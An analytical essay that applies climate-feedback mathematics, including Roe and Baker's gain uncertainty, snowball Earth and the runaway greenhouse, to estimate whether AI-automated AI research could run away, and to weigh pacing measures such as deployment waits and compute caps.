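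Other figures measure how well AI does particular kinds of research. Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

METR's results on a similar problem were less impressive. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that outside contributors compete to train quickly. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost more at first, at roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed, but their returns diminished much more slowly. This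 matters for the middle term because, if AI mainly finds the easy improvements sooner, running more of it will soon add little to research.

Anthropic has also tested its agents on a more open-ended problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers working for about a week closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

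In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked Claude what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the AI's suggestion to the human's 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 per cent for the best model in November 2025. Anthropic selected moments when the human had chosen poorly, so the 64 per cent does not mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The rise between models is more informative, because it suggests that AI is improving at a part of research that people still mostly do.

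Time horizons are also growing quickly. Anthropic puts the doubling time at roughly four months, down from an earlier figure of seven months. METR has reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. But this growth combines the effects of better algorithms, more chips and more researchers, so it does not show how much came from AI's own work.

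The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks its staff spent examining Anthropic's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

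METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

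### Why a doubled pace does not show a runaway

Because the ECI is logarithmic, a model that gains points twice as fast is improving at twice the percentage rate. A bounded feedback with an f of only 0.5 would eventually produce the same doubling.

The pace of progress also doubles at some point during a runaway. The table compares two imaginary laboratories in the simple model of AI research. In both, efficiency starts out growing threefold a year, outside inputs grow steadily, and AI's help begins all at once. The figures give efficiency's growth rate as a multiple of its starting rate.

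| Time since AI began to help | f = 0.7, β = 1 | f = 1.2, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 2 years | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| 3 years | 3.1 | 32 |
| Eventually | 3.3 | no limit |

After a year, no one could tell these two laboratories apart using METR's measurements. The first has a stronger restoring term, but AI also contributes more to its research, so its progress speeds up early and then levels off. Both effects are weaker in the second, and its runaway takes longer to appear.

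The current pace is therefore not enough to estimate f without either separate estimates of κ and β or several years of data showing whether the acceleration fades while outside inputs grow steadily. The second method is not easy to apply to Anthropic because its outside inputs are not growing steadily enough. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

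### The data still missing

Cunningham and colleagues list the figures that laboratories could publish to improve the calibration, and Tadepalli's model needs a few more.

| Term | Most useful missing data |
|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | Training compute of models since 2024, and the cost of running leading models at a fixed level of performance |
| Growth of research effort | Yearly spending on researchers, experiments and AI labour, with an index of their prices |
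| Effect of capability on research | A randomised trial of how much a more capable model adds to research |
| Effect of efficiency on capability | Efficiency gains measured at several scales |
| Share of tasks AI can do | A list of research tasks, with the time each takes and how far AI has automated it |

Some of this information already exists inside the laboratories. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 categories, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI has automated each one. Tadepalli could not use the results because the company published only totals. METR saw much more when it assessed Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Laboratories could instead give sensitive figures to outside auditors or government officials.

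Other data would need new work. For example, total spending is hard to convert into a measure of research effort because compute gets cheaper quickly while wages do not, and no existing price index fits that mix. Better surveys would also help. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to define precisely what kind of speed-up it means and to give its own best estimate. Ideally, an outside organisation would also question employees and managers.

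The trial would address the weakest term. A laboratory could give some randomly chosen teams its newest model while the others kept the previous one, then check whether the difference in their progress reached the 15 per cent per ECI point that the threshold requires. Nobody would have to work without AI, the requirement that spoiled METR's later trial. But the effect of a one-point gap might be too small to detect with a few dozen teams, so the laboratory would probably have to compare models several points apart.

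## What uncertainty about the sum does to the answer

Until laboratories publish better data, every estimate of f will have a wide margin of error. Climate scientists have had the same problem for decades and have found that a modest error in f can cause a large error in the response.

### Why errors grow near the threshold

Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, asked why thirty years of research had barely narrowed the range of warming expected from doubled carbon dioxide. Their answer starts from the gain, 1/(1 − f). For a small change in f, the gain changes by 1/(1 − f)² times as much, and 1/(1 − f)² is the gain squared:

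error in G ≈ G² × error in f

At a gain of 3, an error in f is therefore nine times as large in the gain.

This rule is accurate only for small errors. Larger errors also have a lopsided effect, as Roe and Baker's main example shows. They assume that f is normally distributed with an average of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, which is typical of climate models. The true f is then as likely to be above 0.65 as below it, and has about a two-thirds chance of being between 0.52 and 0.78.

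| f | Distance from the average | Gain | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 2 standard deviations below | 1.6 | 2.0 °C |
| 0.52 | 1 below | 2.1 | 2.5 °C |
| 0.65 | none | 2.9 | 3.4 °C |
| 0.78 | 1 above | 4.5 | 5.5 °C |
| 0.91 | 2 above | 11.1 | 13.3 °C |

The rule gives an error of about 1.3 °C in either direction for one standard deviation, but the warming actually falls by 0.9 °C when f is one standard deviation below its average and rises by 2.0 °C when f is one above. The gap between the fall and the rise is far greater at two standard deviations. A symmetric error in f thus produces a long tail of very high warming. If the average f were only 0.3, the same standard deviation would change the warming by about 0.3 °C.

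The size of a feedback does not affect how much its error matters. In one set of models that Roe and Baker use, water vapour and the lapse rate together contribute 0.42 to f and surface albedo contributes 0.11, but each contribution has a standard deviation of 0.06, so they add equally to the uncertainty in f. Clouds contribute 0.17 with a standard deviation of 0.11, and account for more of the uncertainty than the other two combined.

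Better knowledge of the feedbacks helps less than one might expect. If scientists halved the standard deviation of f from 0.20 to 0.10, the chance of more than 8 °C of warming would drop from 16 to 2 per cent. But the chance of 4.5 to 8 °C would stay at 18 per cent, because that range would gain as much probability from above as it lost below. Roe and Baker therefore expected little narrowing in the next IPCC report. The 2013 report gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, the same range that an American panel had proposed in 1979.

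### The dispute over the long tail

The formula for the gain assumes that each degree of warming returns the same amount of energy as the last. Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another look at climate sensitivity*, objected that this assumption creates the tail. They added a term for feedbacks that change as the planet warms:

(1 − f)/s × ΔT + a × ΔT² = F

If a is positive, the planet gets better at shedding heat as it warms. At f = 1 the first term disappears, but the warming is still finite and equals √(F/a). With a forcing of 4 watts and a equal to 1, the warming would be only 2 °C.

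Roe and Baker (2011), in *Comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity" by Zaliapin and Ghil (2010)*, accepted the algebra but disputed the values of a. In published climate simulations, a was typically between −0.06 and 0.06, and it would have to be almost ten times larger to remove much of the tail. It was negative in four of the twelve results they listed, which makes the tail longer. They also pointed out that their original paper had tested a version that excluded all values of f above 0.85, and that this version still matched published estimates of warming well.

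The reply is convincing for warming up to perhaps 8 °C, the range that matters most in practice, but not for the far end of the tail, where f is close to 1 and even a small value of a has a large effect. With a at 0.06, for example, the warming at f = 1 would be about 8 °C, whereas the simple formula gives no limit.

The blog post *another look at climate sensitivity* (2010), which discusses the paper, notes that if f is above 1, the starting climate would still be unstable even with the extra term. The term can limit how far a runaway goes, but it cannot prevent one from starting.

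The tail also depends on the **prior**, the probabilities that scientists assign before they consider the evidence. Roe and Baker's formula is equivalent to starting with all values of f equally likely. One could instead start with every amount of warming up to 20 °C equally likely. That puts half of the initial probability above 10 °C, where f is between 0.88 and 0.94, even though it sounds just as neutral. The choice of prior matters because the evidence on climate sensitivity is not strong enough to make its effect negligible.

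### How combined evidence narrowed the range

*An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) combined studies of individual feedbacks with the historical record and evidence from ancient climates. Independent lines of evidence can narrow a range even if each is vague. If one shows that the warming is above 3 °C and another shows that it is between 0 and 4 °C, it must be between 3 and 4 °C.

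They found a 66 per cent chance that the warming is between 2.6 and 3.9 °C, which corresponds to an f between about 0.54 and 0.69. When they tried other priors and assumptions, the range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 °C. The best evidence against higher values came from the coldest part of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, when a very sensitive planet should have cooled more than the Earth did.

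Combining evidence still requires judgement. Marvel and Webb (2024), in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*, look back on this assessment, which they helped to write. They separate three choices that affect the answer: which evidence to use, which model to interpret it with, and which prior to start from. Using evidence from the ice age alone, they get a 90 per cent range of 1.2 to 3.7 °C with the assessment's figures for the cooling and its causes. They get 2.6 to 4.7 °C with figures from another study published the same year. The IPCC, which wanted each line of evidence to support the upper limit separately, gave that limit only medium confidence.

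### When the range of f includes 1

Because the climate's f is uncertain, so is the amount of warming, but there is little doubt that warming is bounded. In Roe and Baker's example, the chance that f is 1 or more is about 0.4 per cent, and they dismiss such values as unphysical. For AI research, published estimates of f range from below 1 to above 1.

Even if f were safely below 1, the pace of progress would be very uncertain. Suppose again that efficiency would triple each year without the loop. With f at 0.56, the estimate for research today, efficiency would grow about 12-fold a year once growth settled. It would grow about 8-fold if f were 0.1 lower and 25-fold if f were 0.1 higher. The gain amplifies any error in f, and compounding amplifies it further.

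When the range of f includes 1, an average gain has no meaning. Suppose that f is equally likely to be 0.5, 0.9 or 1.2. The first two values give gains of 2 and 10. The third is a runaway and has no gain, but the formula still gives −5. Averaging all three numbers gives 2.3, compared with 6 for the first two alone, so including the possible runaway makes the expected response look smaller.

Leaving out the values above 1 does not solve the problem. If f is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9, the average gain is 4. If the upper end is 0.99, the average is 8, and at 0.999 it is more than 12. The average rises without limit as the upper end approaches 1, so it mostly reflects the choice of upper end. A more useful summary gives the chance that f is above 1 and, separately, the range of gains if it is not.

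Tadepalli's results show that the gain means little near the threshold. The central estimate of f is 1.07, but the simulation's median is 0.99 because the capability return is sometimes lower than the efficiency return. An f of 0.99 gives a gain of 100, while an f of 1.07 gives no finite gain. Tadepalli sees no meaningful difference between the two values, given the quality of the data.

The difference would also be hard to see at first. In the simple model with outside inputs fixed, β at 1 and efficiency initially growing 3-fold a year, efficiency would be growing 3.0-fold a year after one year if f is 0.99, and 3.3-fold if f is 1.07. After five years, the rates would be 2.8-fold and 6.0-fold. Uncertainty about which side of the threshold research is on therefore matters less for the next year than for the next decade.

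### Tadepalli's simulation

Tadepalli tested how errors in the data affect the answer by drawing values for the model's six inputs at random 200,000 times, from ranges based on published evidence. Efficiency growth, for instance, mostly fell between about 1.5-fold and 7.5-fold a year. An explosion requires both returns to be above 1.

| Returns above 1 | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both | 49 per cent |
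| Capability only | 37 per cent |
| Efficiency only | 7 per cent |
| Neither | 7 per cent |

The 49 per cent is a share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose, and Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. The underlying data are too noisy, and too focused on the past, to support a precise probability.

Tadepalli's finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, since the efficiency return was the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of draws. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

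Tadepalli also calculates how much each input contributes to the uncertainty. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, and learning the other five inputs together would remove 24 per cent. The remaining 31 per cent comes from interactions between efficiency progress and the other inputs. For example, knowing that efficiency progress is fast does little to resolve whether an explosion occurs if research effort is also growing fast. The growth of AI's time horizon, one of the most closely watched figures in the field, contributes almost nothing to the uncertainty because the capability return is usually high enough anyway.

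Marvel and Webb's three choices apply here too. The simulation varies the evidence within a single model, but changing the model can change the answer more. If we leave out the lowest of Tadepalli's four efficiency estimates and keep the same spread, the efficiency return is above 1 in about 70 per cent of draws, rather than 56 per cent. If research also needs experimental compute, and labour has the weight of 0.41 suggested by OpenAI's reported spending, the return is above 1 in only about 3 per cent of draws, and explosions can be no more common than that. An answer near 49 per cent therefore depends heavily on leaving experimental compute out of the model.

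### Past stability as evidence

Climate scientists narrowed their range by adding evidence of a different kind. Comparing the published estimates for AI does not add such evidence, because the estimates share data. Tadepalli, for example, uses figures for the growth of laboratory staff and work by Anson Ho and others on pretraining, as do Cunningham and colleagues. Sherwood and colleagues give the example of measuring the temperature of water, where a second reading from the same thermometer may repeat the first one's error, but a reading from a different kind of instrument reduces it.

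The Earth's past provides this kind of independent evidence about a runaway. Sherwood and colleagues allowed for an unstable climate at the start of their calculation, then concluded that the length and stability of the geological record rule it out. Volcanic eruptions and changes in the Earth's orbit have repeatedly disturbed the climate. If f had been 1 or more near today's temperature, these disturbances would have grown until the climate was very different, so it could not have stayed near that temperature for long.

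The argument is weaker for climates unlike today's. Roe and Baker suggest that the climate may have been very sensitive during some periods, such as the "snowball Earth" episodes, when ice may have covered most of the planet.

AI has no comparable history of doing research. The closest counterpart is the record of human research, in which ideas have become harder to find. Tadepalli cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, as evidence for this restoring term. AI research shows the same pattern on a small scale, since developers have already made some of the easiest improvements, such as removing duplicate text from training data and better balancing model size with the amount of data.

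This record counts against a runaway. If β were zero or negative, a constant number of researchers could have kept technology growing at a constant or rising rate, but this has not happened. Research has also long benefited from its own products, including computers, without running away. Anyone who expects a runaway from AI therefore has to explain what has changed.

One answer is that each gain in efficiency now adds AI researchers, which Tadepalli compares to population growth. That loop was almost absent from the historical record. The Earth's past is evidence about the whole sum of feedbacks, because water vapour, ice and clouds all responded to each disturbance. The history of research is evidence about β when κ was close to zero, so it could have looked just as stable whether f with AI researchers turns out to be 0.5 or 2.

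The record provides values of β, but they differ too much between fields to settle the question. Suppose that AI did all the research in a field, that each doubling of the technology doubled the number of AI researchers, and that λ were 1. Then f would be 5 with the β of 0.2 from computer chips, and 0.33 with the β of 3 from the US economy as a whole. Ideas became harder to find in both cases, but the feedback would remain bounded only in the second.

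## How long each round of improvement takes

The feedback factor determines whether a response settles or runs away, but not how long either takes. In the climate, the delay comes mostly from the oceans, which absorb a lot of heat before the surface finishes warming. In AI research, it comes from the loop time, which is how long one improvement takes to make a successor system better at research.

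### A sensitive climate settles slowly

Roe adds the oceans to the feedback equation with a quantity C, the heat that it takes to warm one square metre of the planet by a degree. The larger the remaining energy imbalance, the faster the surface warms:

C × rate of warming = F − (1 − f)/s × ΔT

The solution approaches its final value with a response time of

C × s / (1 − f)

After one response time, the planet has completed about 63 per cent of its eventual warming. The eventual warming and the response time are both proportional to the gain, 1/(1 − f), so doubling the gain doubles both. With strong feedbacks, each degree of warming cancels less of the imbalance, so the planet must warm more to cancel all of it.

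The table compares two planets after a doubling of carbon dioxide. Without feedbacks, both would have a response time of two years.

| Time | f = 0.64 | f = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.56 °C | 0.58 °C |
| 5 years | 2.0 °C | 2.4 °C |
| 20 years | 3.3 °C | 5.3 °C |
| Eventually | 3.4 °C | 6.1 °C |

The first year of warming provides almost no information about f, because both planets start warming at the same rate, F/C. The real Earth responds more slowly than either, because heat also sinks into the deep ocean. Roe notes that if heat entered the deep ocean purely by diffusion, the response time would grow with the square of the gain.

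### AI research settles sooner

In the research equation, the growth rate of efficiency, g, changes each year by a proportion λn + κ × g − β × g. Multiplying by g gives the change itself:

dg/dt = g × (λn − (β − κ) × g)

Suppose that research is growing at its old steady rate, λn/β, when AI begins to help all at once. With f below 1, the growth rate after t years, as a multiple of the old one, is

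G / (1 + (G − 1) × e^(−λnt))

This equals 1 at the start and approaches the gain, G. The time to reach 90 per cent of the new rate is ln(9 × (G − 1)) / λn, so it depends on the logarithm of the gain. The next table uses the same two-year response time for the climate. For AI research, it assumes that β is 1 and that efficiency would triple each year without the loop.

| Gain | Climate: time to 90 per cent of the final warming | AI research: time to 90 per cent of the final growth rate |
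|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 years | 2.0 years |
| 10 | 46 years | 4.0 years |
| 100 | 461 years | 6.2 years |

A stronger loop weakens the net restoring effect, β − κ. On its own, this would slow the approach to a steady state, as it does in the climate. But a stronger loop also makes efficiency grow faster, so ideas get harder to find sooner. Near the new steady growth rate, these two effects cancel, and the gap between the current rate and the steady rate shrinks by two thirds each year whether the gain is 2 or 100. Settling takes longer at a high gain only because the growth rate has further to rise.

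A strong loop therefore becomes detectable earlier in research than in the climate, though not by much. At the old steady growth rate, growing inputs exactly offset the growing difficulty of research. When AI starts to help, the growth rate at first rises by a proportion κ × g a year, so its early acceleration directly measures κ. But κ differs little between loops with very different gains. With β at 1, gains of 2, 10 and 100 correspond to κ values of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. After one year the growth rates would be 1.5, 2.5 and 2.9 times the old one, and after five years 2.0, 9.6 and 71 times. In practice even κ would be hard to measure, because AI's help arrived gradually and outside inputs have grown unevenly.

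Roe explains that a climate with strong feedbacks recovers slowly from disturbances, so its temperature wanders further from the average. The simple research model lacks this other warning sign, because its growth rate recovers from a small disturbance equally fast at every f below 1.

### The limit on amplification

The research equation lets each gain in efficiency help the next round of research immediately. Burtsev instead includes the loop time, τ. A small lead over the expected path makes research harder at once, but its benefit through AI arrives only after τ:

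rate of change of lead = v × (χa × lead one loop time ago − σ × lead now)

As before, v is the speed of progress, σ is the rate at which research gets harder, and χa is the benefit that carries over to a successor system.

The delay doesn't move the threshold. When the reproduction number R, which is χa/σ, equals exactly 1, the lead stays constant, so it makes no difference whether the benefit comes from today's lead or from an equal one six months ago. Above the threshold, however, the delay limits how fast the lead can grow. However much effort a laboratory adds, the amplification rate cannot exceed

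ln(R) / τ

In this limit, research is so fast that nearly all the time is spent waiting for the next system. The lead then grows by a factor of R in each loop time.

If R is 1.5 and the loop takes six months, the limit is 0.81 a year, so the lead grows 2.25-fold each year. If the loop takes one month, the limit is 4.9 a year and the lead grows 130-fold. The table shows how much a small lead would grow in a year at different speeds of research, with σ at 1.

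| Speed of research, v | No delay | One-month loop | Six-month loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65-fold | 1.56-fold | 1.34-fold |
| 10 | 148-fold | 10-fold | 1.97-fold |
| 100 | 5 × 10²¹-fold | 78-fold | 2.21-fold |
| Unlimited | no limit | 130-fold | 2.25-fold |

With a six-month loop, raising the speed v from 10 to 100 makes growth only slightly faster. Shortening the loop to one month while keeping v at 10 has a much larger effect. When R is just above the threshold, growth is slow in any case. With R at 1.05, v at 1 and a six-month loop, a lead would take about 21 years to double.

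The limit applies to the growth of a lead, not to progress as a whole. In Burtsev's most extreme scenario, the loop time is 0.5 years, yet AI goes from AGI to ASI in 0.45 years, compared with 72 years without AI's help. The first AGI's improvements would not yet have fed back by then, so all of AI's contribution during the transition would have come from systems below the AGI level. These values are illustrative, but the scenario shows that a long loop does not guarantee a slow transition once a strong feedback is under way.

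### What infinite progress would require

In the research equation, efficiency becomes infinite after 21.8 months if f is 1.5 and outside inputs are fixed. That result depends on gains in efficiency feeding back into research instantly. In the next table, AI's contribution to research improves only when a successor system arrives, at fixed intervals. The other assumptions stay the same: efficiency starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 3-fold a year, and β is 1.

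| Time | No delay | Three-month loop | Six-month loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.9 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 1.5 years | 32 | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| 2 years | no value | 27 | 11 |
| 3 years | no value | 10,300 | 124 |
| 4 years | no value | 7 × 10¹⁵ | 15,400 |

With the delay, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total can't become infinite by then. Growth still keeps accelerating, so the feedback is still a runaway.

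*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* turns this observation into a theorem. In mathematics, a quantity has a singularity if it grows beyond every limit before some date. Ord proves that progress made in separate rounds has a singularity if and only if two conditions both hold: the loop times shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite, and capability grows without bound as the rounds continue.

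In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process that meets both conditions. Suppose that AI systems do all the work of doubling the speed of computer chips, and that the first doubling takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into four years, because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 4. Ord points out that each doubling of real chips has needed more researchers and money than the last, and that factories take time to produce a new generation of chips.

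Loop times can also shrink towards zero too slowly to produce a singularity, however much each round adds. If the rounds take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the first ten take 2.9 years in total and the first million take 14.4. There is no singularity because the total time grows without limit.

This can make the theorem a poor guide to which process is more dramatic. In one of Ord's examples, the time taken by the nth round shrinks as 1/n, and each round multiplies capability A by 2^A. In another, the time shrinks slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, but the nth round adds only 1/n to capability. Only the second process has a singularity. Yet if both start with a capability of 1 and their first rounds take a year, the first reaches a number with 620 digits in just over two years, while the second reaches about 3. The second reaches its singularity after about a century.

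Loop time is also different from doubling time, the figure people usually quote for AI progress. In the table above, the doubling time for efficiency keeps getting shorter, although the loop time stays fixed at three or six months. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their loop times, especially for pretraining and for later training on problems whose answers a computer can check.

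### A faster exponential, then a plateau

Ord thinks it very unlikely that loop times can shrink to zero. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the software that gives it instructions and tools. But that software is a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, so the gains would probably run out unless the model itself improved. A loop that improves pretraining takes months, and one that replaces the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

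If loop times have a minimum, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through four phases:

1. AI capability grows exponentially at the pace of human research.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the loops get shorter, so the growth rate rises.
3. The loops reach their minimum length, and growth continues at a much faster but constant rate.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and growth slows to a plateau.

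Suppose each round doubles efficiency. As rounds shortened from six months to a minimum of one month, growth would rise from 4-fold to 4,096-fold a year, then stay at that rate until efficiency approached the ceiling.

The constant rate in the third phase depends on Ord's assumption that each round multiplies capability by the same factor. In the research equation with fixed outside inputs, this happens only at f = 1, but growing inputs can also keep the rate constant when f is below 1, so Ord's path does not depend on a runaway.

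The plateau could come at the ultimate limits of intelligence or much earlier, at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. A major discovery could then start another rise.

A bounded acceleration could still be dangerous. Ord's tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year, leaving safety research and public debate less time to respond unless they sped up too. It would also widen the gap between competitors, because a laboratory three months ahead would have a lead equal to two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

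### Adding delay or weakening the loop

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced two measures that affect timing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The first delayed the pretraining of the company's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei explains that the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around it, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The second is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

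The training delay postpones one round of improvement but doesn't make later loops longer or weaker. Researchers also keep finding improvements while they wait, and the postponed model can use them. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median estimate of forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which is that dangerous capabilities will arrive two to three days later, far less than six weeks. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

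The 14-day wait would lengthen every loop that uses a new model. The group estimates that keeping it throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei also proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The group estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months, generously assuming that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

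Burtsev's formula shows why a wait matters more when loops are short. This table shows how much a small lead grows in a year at the limit, assuming R is 1.5 and the whole wait is added to the loop time.

| Added wait | Six-month loop | One-month loop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25-fold | 130-fold |
| 14 days | 2.1-fold | 28-fold |
| 60 days | 1.8-fold | 5.1-fold |
| 90 days | 1.7-fold | 3.4-fold |

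The lead grows in every row, because waiting does not reduce R. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thinks a 14-day wait would effectively limit the "recursive" part of recursive self-improvement. This is partly right, because if every round had to include the wait, at most 26 rounds could follow one another in a year, and Ord's theorem would rule out a singularity. But a runaway could still continue. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the wait wholly inadequate. Even on what Häggström calls the optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude will precede the decisive level of capability, the waits would total only 84 days.

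A limit on research compute instead lowers the speed of research, v. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that laboratories use no more than 15 per cent of their compute for research on capabilities. They estimate that starting the limit in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

The research equation gives a similar figure for a bounded loop. In Larsen and Dean's example accounts for a laboratory, this research uses 64 per cent of compute before the cut. If all research effort fell in the same proportion, from 64 to 15, and then tripled each year as before, it would take 1.3 years to return to its old level. Progress would end up 1.3 years behind its old path for any f below 1, because the loop magnifies the lost progress and the later growth rate by the same factor.

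A cut in AI R&D compute slows research at once, but the growth rate then recovers, while a deployment lag makes every later round of improvement take longer. Consistent with this, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) concludes that the best policy would combine the two if political feasibility were no obstacle.

They also discuss a freeze, which would weaken the loop itself by barring laboratories from using models above a chosen level of capability for AI research. Further gains above that level would no longer produce better AI researchers, so this loop's contribution to κ would fall to zero. The revenue loop would remain as long as laboratories could still sell their better models.

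## When the system changes its own feedback terms

A legal freeze on using new models for research would change κ. But κ and β can also change without any rule, because research has progressed or because the AI systems doing the research have changed how it is done. The feedback sum treats both as constants. Climate scientists face a milder version of this problem, since the Earth's feedbacks depend on its temperature.

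### A feedback that strengthens with warming

The extra term that Zaliapin and Ghil added for feedbacks that vary with warming can also be written as a change in f. Roe explains that adding up feedbacks replaces a curve with the straight line that touches it at today's climate, and gives a second-order correction that puts some of the curve back. If f changes by h for each degree of warming, and the planet's response without feedbacks stays the same, then

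ΔT = s × F / (1 − f − ½ × h × ΔT)

The ½ appears because f changes gradually. Averaged over the whole warming, it has made only half of its total change.

The table uses today's f of 0.64 and shows the warming after one, two and three doublings of carbon dioxide.

| Change in f per degree | One doubling | Two doublings | Three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 3.1 °C | 5.8 °C | 8.3 °C |
| none | 3.4 °C | 6.8 °C | 10.2 °C |
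| +0.02 | 3.8 °C | 9.0 °C | no balance |

In the last row, f would reach 1 at 18 °C of warming, and the planet could balance a forcing of at most about 10.5 watts per square metre, or 2.7 doublings. A third doubling would start a runaway, although f is well below 1 today. The value of 0.02 is only an example, but it lies within the range Roe and Baker reported for climate simulations in their 2011 reply. A correction with a single extra term is unreliable so far from today's climate, so the runaway is not a forecast.

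Scientists need more data to estimate h than to estimate f. Roe notes that most studies compare one undisturbed climate with one disturbed climate, and two points cannot show whether a line is curved. An estimate for AI research that averages AI's help over more than a year of progress cannot show curvature either.

### How ice could cover the Earth

*Notes on a catastrophe* (Roe and Baker, 2010) applies the feedback sum to a case where f does pass 1. Geological evidence suggests that ice covered all or nearly all of the Earth several times, more than 600 million years ago. The paper's simple model divides the planet by latitude. Ice forms where the average temperature is below −10 °C and doubles the share of sunlight the surface reflects, from 30 to 60 per cent.

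Suppose the edge of the ice moves slightly towards the equator. The stronger sunlight there tends to melt the ice back, which is the restoring term. But the larger ice sheet also cools the rest of the planet, so more heat flows away from the ice edge. The feedback factor is the cooling from this heat loss divided by the warming from the stronger sunlight.

Near the equator, sunlight hardly varies with latitude, so a further advance of the ice brings almost no extra warming. The restoring term shrinks towards zero while the cooling grows. As long as some heat flows between latitudes, f must pass 1 somewhere, whatever the model's other values. The next table applies Roe and Baker's formula. It assumes that a place exports extra heat to other latitudes for each degree it is warmer than the global average, and that this is 1.5 times the extra heat it radiates to space for each degree it warms.

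| Latitude of the ice edge | f |
|---|---|
| 75° | 0.33 |
| 60° | 0.46 |
| 45° | 0.70 |
| 30° | 1.20 |
| 15° | 2.6 |

With these values, f reaches 1 when the ice edge is at about 35° latitude. In another version of the model, where heat flow depends on local temperature differences, the threshold is about 37°. Once the ice passes the threshold, it spreads to the equator without further forcing.

The climate has another restoring term, but it fails to prevent this. Rainwater containing carbon dioxide reacts with rock, which removes the gas from the air. This reaction slows in a colder climate, so carbon dioxide from volcanoes builds up and warms the planet. *How did the snowball earths end?* compares the process to bad brakes on a truck because it works far too slowly to stop the ice. A restoring term therefore belongs in the sum only if it acts as fast as the feedback it opposes.

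### The runaway greenhouse

The Earth could also lose its stability by overheating. Goldblatt and Watson (2012) explain in *The Runaway Greenhouse* that this would happen because a hot, wet atmosphere can radiate only a limited amount of heat, not simply because today's water-vapour feedback had become stronger.

Heat escapes to space mainly from the height where the air above is thin enough to let it through. At present, warming the surface also warms the air at that height, and some heat escapes directly from the ground. In a much hotter climate, water vapour blocks the heat from the ground. Further warming evaporates more of the ocean, but this only adds vapour at the bottom of the atmosphere. The air that radiates to space stays at the same temperature, because that temperature now depends only on the pressure at which water condenses. The planet then radiates the same amount of heat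 however hot its surface gets, so the restoring term has fallen to zero.

If the planet absorbs more sunlight than this limit, it keeps warming until the whole ocean has evaporated. Goldblatt and Watson estimate that warming stops at a surface temperature of around 1,400 kelvin (about 1,100 °C), where the planet emits shorter wavelengths that water vapour blocks less well.

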